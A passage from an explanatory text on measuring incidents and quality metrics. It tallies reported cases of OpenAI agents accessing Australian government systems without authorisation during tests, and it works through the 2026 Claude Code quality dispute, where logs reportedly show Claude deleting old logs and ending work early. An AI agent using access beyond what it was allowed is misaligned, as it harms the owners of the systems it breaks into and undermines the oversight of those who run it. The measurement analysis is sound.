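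Sources also disagree about how severe the case was. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* states that the agent retrieved credentials, while OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence of that. The first rating of an incident is often provisional, so a log of severity counts should keep both the original rating and any later correction.

In a third case, OpenAI took months to detect an incident, then reported it within days. One of its agents accessed non-public fire statistics in a web application of the New South Wales parks service, also in June. Cybernews reports that OpenAI learned of this on a Tuesday, which must have been 29 September, and notified Australia's signals intelligence agency on 1 October after a 48-hour review.

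| System accessed | Access | OpenAI noticed | OpenAI gave notice | Time to detection | Time to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July, with the link made on 20 July | By 21 July | 8–9 days | About 1 day after making the link |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 54 days | About 30 days |
| New South Wales parks service | June | 29 September | 1 October | 3–4 months | 2 days |

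According to Infobae, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. If he meant the parks case, real-time monitoring can't explain the quick notification, because the access happened about three months before OpenAI found it. The 48 hours would be the time OpenAI took to review the discovery and report it. A company that publishes only its time from discovery to notification can look quick even when it takes months to discover an incident.

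### Why the count for June kept rising

By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of data for unintended actions, according to TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. OpenAI had contacted more than 100 organisations about possible attacks, although it stressed that a notice doesn't confirm a breach. With the New South Wales parks case, it had alerted six Australian government bodies.

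The June count therefore depended on when someone read it. A chart made in July would have shown no cases of unauthorised access to Australian government systems in June. By the end of September, an updated chart would have shown several, because OpenAI had searched more of the records. A chart should give the date of the latest search. It should also separate confirmed breaches from possible ones, so that cautious warnings don't count against the company that sends them.

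Even after a search is finished, people can disagree about what to count. Officials described some of the contact between OpenAI's agents and Australian government sites as "entirely normal". According to Cybernews, the Australian broadcaster ABC later reported that hundreds of agents had spent almost a week trying different ways to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A count of successful break-ins would omit failed attempts like these. Attempts should be counted separately, with a rule for whether a hundred agents trying the same site count once or a hundred times.

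Average detection times have a similar bias. Suppose two break-ins happen on the same day, and a company finds one after 8 days and the other after 100. On day 30 it will report an average of 8 days, and on day 100 the average will jump to 54, even if the company has become no slower at finding break-ins. The early average includes only quick discoveries because the slow ones haven't happened yet. To compare two months fairly, the company can wait until 30 days after the later month ends, then count how many break-ins from each month it found within 30 days of the event. It still can't calculate what share of all break-ins it found, because it doesn't know the total.

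Reporting deadlines need equally careful definitions. In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review prompted by the Medicare case. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only asks officials to consider reporting deadlines and doesn't set a rule or a start date, though Infobae describes the result as a duty to report uncontrolled behaviour immediately. A deadline that runs from the day of discovery could shorten a delay like the 30 days after discovery in the Medicare case, but not the 54 days before discovery. It could also discourage companies from searching old records, since each discovery would create a new obligation. Requiring companies to monitor high-risk runs as they happen, and to disclose what share of those runs they monitor, would address the longer delay.

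## Finding out why a metric moved: the Claude Code dispute of 2026

An alarm shows that a metric has moved, but not why. A team can check the possible explanations in this order:

| Check | Question | Example of what it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Does the same share of events still reach the log? | An update that loses the records of crashes |
| Definition | Does the metric still count the same thing? | A new tool that the counting rule doesn't recognise |
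| Case mix | Did the users, the tasks or the way of working change? | A move to unfamiliar projects, which standardisation can partly correct for |
| Configuration | Did anyone change the model version, settings or instructions? | A new default |
| System | Does the system behave worse on the same work with the same configuration? | A server fault, like those at Anthropic in 2025 |

The early checks take little effort, and the later ones depend on them. Without them, an engineer could spend a week looking for a fault in a model when missing records caused the whole change. Finding one cause doesn't rule out the others, since several can act at once.

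In spring 2026, during a dispute about Claude Code, a user published metrics from his own logs, and Anthropic later published its findings. This public evidence makes it possible to work through the checks and see how much each one can establish.

### The complaint

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed an issue titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates" in Claude Code's public GitHub repository (issue 42796). The issue drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026).

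Ben Vanik posted the full analysis on GitHub under his username, as benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It covers 6,852 session files from four software projects, with 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. The names of the periods are the analysis's own:

| Metric | Good (30 Jan–12 Feb) | Transition (13 Feb–7 Mar) | Degraded (8–23 Mar) | Late (24 Mar–1 Apr) |
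|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Not given |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | Not given |
| Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Visible self-corrections, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |

Vanik concludes that Claude did less research before editing because its reasoning had become shallower. Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Claude Code used to store that text in the session files. It stopped doing so between 5 and 12 March, but each block of reasoning still came with a signature, a string of characters. In 7,146 blocks that had both the text and a signature, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971, so Vanik used signature length to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning. The estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters before 9 February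 to 720 in late February and 560 in early March.

### Checking the records

January is the month Vanik remembers as normal, but most of its logs no longer exist. He writes that Claude deleted them. The baseline is therefore two weeks long, and it wasn't stable. The agent's reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the first few days to 6.3 in the next week and 5.2 in the week after that.

The analysis mostly gives rates, but a reader can recover approximate counts. In the good period, 72 unread edits made up 6.2 per cent of all edits, so there were about 1,160 edits. Edits were 7.1 per cent of tool calls, so there were about 16,400 calls. The same arithmetic works for the next two periods, and the late period is what remains of the total:

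| Period | Edits | Tool calls | Tool calls per day | Interruptions | Interruptions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,160 | 16,400 | 1,200 | 15 | 1 |
| Transition | 14,400 | 109,000 | 4,700 | 210 | 9 |
| Degraded | 14,900 | 97,000 | 6,100 | 570 | 36 |
| Late | Unknown | 13,000 | 1,400 | 140 | 16 |

Fifteen interruptions is a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 calls, but that is still well below 5.9. The changes in the other metrics are also far too large to be sampling noise.

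Vanik's request records for February are almost certainly incomplete. He reports 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, an 80-fold rise that he attributes partly to the agent wasting effort. January and February together have only 1,595 recorded requests. Even if he made all of them by 12 February, the 16,400 tool calls of the good period would average more than ten per request. By comparison, Christie's own Claude Code logs from the same winter, analysed in *Claude Code EAP Report* (2026), contain 30,770 tool calls in 34,695 requests, or fewer than one per request. The 80-fold rise is therefore unreliable, and so is the estimated rise in cost from $345 to $42,121. Reads per edit isn't affected, because it doesn't use the request records.

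### Checking the definitions

An unread edit in this analysis is an edit to a file that the agent hadn't read in its "recent tool history". The analysis doesn't state how far back that history goes, or whether the count excludes edits to files the agent had just created.

Subagents, which the main agent starts to do research or review code, are a bigger problem. In March, they made 26 per cent of requests. If a subagent reads six files and reports back, and the analysis searches only the main agent's records, the edit that follows will look careless. Christie found that 69 per cent of the subagents started by Opus 4.6 were read-only researchers, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.5, so a change of model could move reading out of the main record without reducing it. Claude Code also hands some tasks to the cheaper Haiku more often than users expect, according to Reddit users cited in InfoQ's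 *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). An analyst should split the metric by the model that made each call.

METR (2026) warned that when one Claude Code session starts another, the model's messages can look like ones a person typed. METR checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. Vanik's projects included a system for running many agents together, so his measures of frustration in user prompts need the same check.

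Vanik built a script that searches Claude's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" or "known limitation" and forces the agent to keep working when it finds one. The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This count is one of the most striking numbers in the analysis but also the weakest, because a live script can't fire before someone installs it, and Vanik added each phrase after Claude had used it in an incident. The zero before 8 March would be meaningful only if he had run the finished script over the February transcripts. The script also matches "pre-existing" anywhere in a message, so it would count "I reused the pre-existing helper function" as dodging responsibility.

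The total doesn't add up either, since the categories sum to 149 and the daily counts to 176. Claude wrote the analysis from what a closing note describes as its own logs. If the model had become careless with code, it could also have made arithmetic errors. The post includes the phrase detector's code but not the scripts behind the other metrics, so outsiders can't recalculate them. Christie also had help from Claude, but his scripts insert most of the figures directly into the text, which reduces copying errors.

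Some of the percentages are based on very few cases. The word "simplest" became 642 per cent more common in Vanik's prompts, which works out at a rise from about 4 uses to 18.

The estimates of reasoning length need more care than the correlation suggests. The 7,146 blocks that established it all had visible text, so the method assumes that signatures work the same way for hidden reasoning. If they do, the results count against Vanik's own account of March. The analysis also gives medians by time of day:

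| Period | Working hours | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January–7 March | 553 characters | 607 characters |
| 8 March–1 April | 589 characters | 485 characters |

Reasoning was about as long after 8 March as in the five weeks before. The earlier medians are also close to the early March estimate of 560, which suggests the high baseline of 2,200 comes from a small share of the blocks.

Vanik also argues that Anthropic began to ration reasoning by server load, citing a gap between the best and worst hours of the day that grew from 2.6-fold to 8.8-fold. But the best hour has only 13 blocks, and the gap falls back to 2.6-fold without the two hours that have 50 blocks or fewer.

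### Checking the case mix

Laurenzo's issue described a "very consistent, high complexity work environment", according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. The complexity may have been consistent, but the work expanded. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE, a compiler project. In early March, he scaled up to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects.

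At least 48 per cent of March's requests in the four analysed projects were for work outside the two parts of IREE he worked on in February, whichever two those were. New projects have fewer files to read. They also need more new files, which might explain why the share of changes that wrote a whole file rose from 4.9 to 10.0 per cent.

The new projects probably don't explain the whole drop. If 52 per cent of edits stayed in the old projects and the agent still made 6.6 reads per edit there, the overall figure would be 3.4 even if it read nothing in the new ones, but the actual figure was 2.0. Either the new projects took a much larger share of edits than of requests, or the agent read less on the old projects too. Vanik could settle this by calculating the metric for each project, since the session files are already sorted by project.

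Interruptions are ambiguous evidence. Between the good and degraded periods, tool calls per day rose fivefold, while Vanik wrote about as many prompts in March as in February. He had less attention to spare for each call, which should have lowered the interruption rate. Instead it rose more than sixfold, which is decent evidence that something really had got worse.

The later doubling, from 5.9 to 11.4, is much less convincing. Interruptions per day fell by more than half, but tool calls fell by about three-quarters. By then Vanik had stopped running many agents at once and gone back to supervising single sessions, and a person who watches one session closely will notice more to interrupt.

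### Checking the configuration

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on GitHub and copied his reply to the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He made three main points:

- Hiding the reasoning was a change to the display only. It didn't affect how much Claude reasoned, but it did remove the text from the files that Vanik analysed.
- On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking by default. The model now decided for itself how long to reason, where earlier models had worked to a set budget.
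- On 3 March, the default effort level for Opus 4.6 became medium. Claude Code announced this in a dialog and let users change it back.

Outsiders can't confirm the first point, but Vanik's own medians, which stayed flat across 8 March, support it. Cherny suggested that Claude may have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning. That can't explain the estimated 67 per cent fall in reasoning, which came before anyone hid the text. Cherny attributed the fall to the two changes of default, which he dated to February. But one of them happened on 3 March, too late to shorten reasoning in late February, so only the other, adaptive thinking, could have caused the fall.

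Users can check for themselves whether a metric moved after a release. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) gives a version number and date for every release, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's spokesperson said the effort change was listed there. But releases are frequent. Versions 2.1.113 and 2.1.114, for example, came out on consecutive days in April. Some release will therefore come shortly before any change in a metric, so a matching date is weak evidence that the release caused the change.

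A changelog may also differ from what users get, because it records what the company meant to ship. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user still found an instruction in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced its removal. Logging the settings used for each request is safer than relying on the changelog. Vanik's analysis doesn't give the effort level of his sessions, so it can't show whether the new default applied to them.

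The switch to Opus 4.6 was itself a configuration change, and it happened during the "good" period. Vanik doesn't separate the models, but Christie compared them across 2,837 tasks from December to mid-February. Opus 4.6 reasoned in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for Opus 4.5, but at greater length when it did (4,067 characters on average, compared with 2,578). It also spent 2.3 times as long exploring the code and rewrote its own edits less often. Christie ran 529 statistical tests and corrected for the risk of false positives from running so many. His logs also come from one person, and only 13 days of them cover the new model. Still, given these results, it is hard to argue that Opus 4.6 simply read less for everyone.

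### What Anthropic found

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed three problems in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic said its API wasn't affected.

| Problem | Started | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March (Cherny gave 3 March) | 7 April |
| A bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning in some sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
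| An instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and 100 in most final answers | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic had lowered the default effort level to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and Anthropic now calls the change the wrong trade-off.

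The bug came from an attempt to save money for users who returned to an old session. After an hour without activity, the conversation is no longer in the cache, so the model has to process everything again. Anthropic meant to shorten the conversation by dropping old reasoning once at that point, but the program kept dropping it with every later request and left only the most recent block. The conversation still contained Claude's actions but not the earlier reasoning behind them, so Claude repeated itself and chose tools oddly. Each deletion also changed the conversation, which made the next request miss the cache. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than they expected.

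Code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product all failed to catch the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Anthropic calls this a corner case, and it may be rare in testing. But in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) says he had 11 such sessions open as he wrote and estimates that he spends more time in idle sessions than in fresh ones. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so some users who blamed the bug may never have encountered it.

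Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks and saw no decline. It then removed one line of the system prompt at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop.

### The dates side by side

InfoQ judged that the symptoms in the user's analysis align closely with Anthropic's three causes. The symptoms do, but the dates fit much less well:

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | What changed |
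|---|---|---|
| 26 January (from 30 January) | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking became the default on 9 February |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort became the default; Claude Code began hiding reasoning; Vanik scaled up |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Claude Code finished hiding reasoning |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | The bug began on 26 March |
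| 30 March (to 1 April) | 1.6 | |

The length limit came two weeks after the logs end, so it can't explain anything in them. The bug overlaps with only the last seven days of the logs. The lower effort level overlaps with the whole degraded period and may well have contributed to it. But reads per edit had fallen from 5.2 to 2.8 in mid-February, more than two weeks before that change.

The logs therefore show that the agent's recorded behaviour on Vanik's work changed a great deal, and that the change began in February, before Anthropic's account starts in March. They don't support the analysis's claim that the decline tracks the hiding of reasoning "precisely", because reads per edit fell only from 2.5 in the week before 8 March to 2.2 in the week after.

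Nobody has publicly explained the fall in mid-February. Adaptive thinking is the most obvious possible cause, since it became the default a week earlier and the estimated length of reasoning fell at about the same time. The new model, heavier use of subagents and a change in the work could each have contributed. Willison's conclusion that the models weren't the cause follows from Anthropic's account of March and April, but it doesn't explain the fall in February.

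### What the user can see and what the provider can see

Another user's complaint produced better evidence about adaptive thinking than the 6,852 session files did. The user gave Anthropic the identifiers of five poor sessions, and bcherny compared the transcripts with the company's telemetry. Every request had used high effort, so the new default effort level wasn't the cause. Claude had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented a fact, such as the version of a payment company's API, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

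Neither side could have found this alone, because the user knew which answers were false, while Anthropic knew the effort level and whether any reasoning had taken place. The five sessions were picked for being bad, so they can't show how often this happens. Turns without reasoning may also differ from the others in other ways. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One user in the thread found that this helped enormously, but the user who had reported the five sessions tried it and still got poor results. Anthropic's April post doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes.

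Providers can also check their interpretation of transcripts against a second source, which Vanik did not have. In its study of expertise in Claude Code, Anthropic had a model label sessions by purpose, then compared the labels with telemetry on whether any lines of code had changed. More than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as writing code contained code changes.

A provider's averages over millions of users can hide harm to a minority. A smaller dispute in early April was about an update that had cut the time a conversation stays in the cache from an hour to five minutes. Brunelle, in *The Claude Coding Vibes Are Getting Worse*, quotes a reply that the change was not a regression because it lowered total cost "across the request mix". Even if total cost fell, a developer who pauses for ten minutes between messages could still pay more.

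### Tests that could separate the causes

The most direct test is to replay fixed tasks. Vanik could pick 50 of his February tasks, restore the code as it stood before each one, and give Claude the original prompt at both high and medium effort, with adaptive thinking on and off at each level. Users can change both settings. If unread edits rise only when adaptive thinking is on, that would be evidence that it caused the February fall. He should repeat each task several times and also check whether the finished code works. The replay can't restore Anthropic's servers as they were in February, so it wouldn't reveal a server fault from that time.

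Benchmark scores are comparable only if the tasks are the same each time. In April, the makers of the BridgeBench benchmark declared Opus 4.6 "nerfed", saying its accuracy had dropped from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out in Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the results had barely changed.

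MarginLab, an independent tracker, runs Claude Code every day on the same set of software problems, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. In January, which Vanik remembers as a good month, the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4 per cent over a month, according to qwesr123's *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*. The tracker always uses the newest release and the best available model, so it can detect a decline but can't show whether the release or the model caused it.

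Small declines also take many runs to confirm. If the agent solves half of the tasks, detecting a fall of 4 percentage points takes about 2,400 runs before and 2,400 after, by the earlier formula for comparing two rates. Using the same tasks both times reduces this number somewhat. Replaying only short, fresh sessions would not have revealed the reasoning bug, however many runs were included, so some test sessions have to sit idle for more than an hour.

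Anthropic could run a different test on data it already has. Some users chose high effort before 4 March, and the setting carries over between sessions, so the new default didn't affect them. Suppose that unread edits rose from 8 to 14 per cent among these users and from 10 to 22 per cent among those whom the default moved to medium. The new default can't have caused the first group's rise of 6 points. If the second group would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the lower effort level accounts for its other 6 points. That assumption is more plausible if the two groups moved together before March, which Anthropic can check. If both got worse in mid-February, that would also show that Vanik's experience was common.

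Users of other products offer a rougher comparison. Cursor is a rival coding tool that also runs Claude. On its forum, Peter_Jaeger complained of buggy code and unfinished plans in a post titled *Is Opus 4.6 broken?* Someone replied that Cursor sets reasoning to high by default. If Cursor's logs showed the same decline on the same dates, faults in Claude Code couldn't be the whole explanation. A forum complaint can't establish such a decline, because people complain about every model.

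Any user can check whether repeated reads and odd tool calls became more common after a session's first break of more than an hour. If the bug was the cause, this should happen only between 26 March and 10 April. Breaks before 26 March serve as a comparison, because people may also change tasks after a break. Vanik's timestamps would allow this check for the last week of his logs. Extending the logs to the end of April would also test the other explanations. If reads per edit stayed near 2 after Anthropic had restored high effort and fixed the bug, neither the reduced effort nor the bug could be the main reason the ratio was low.
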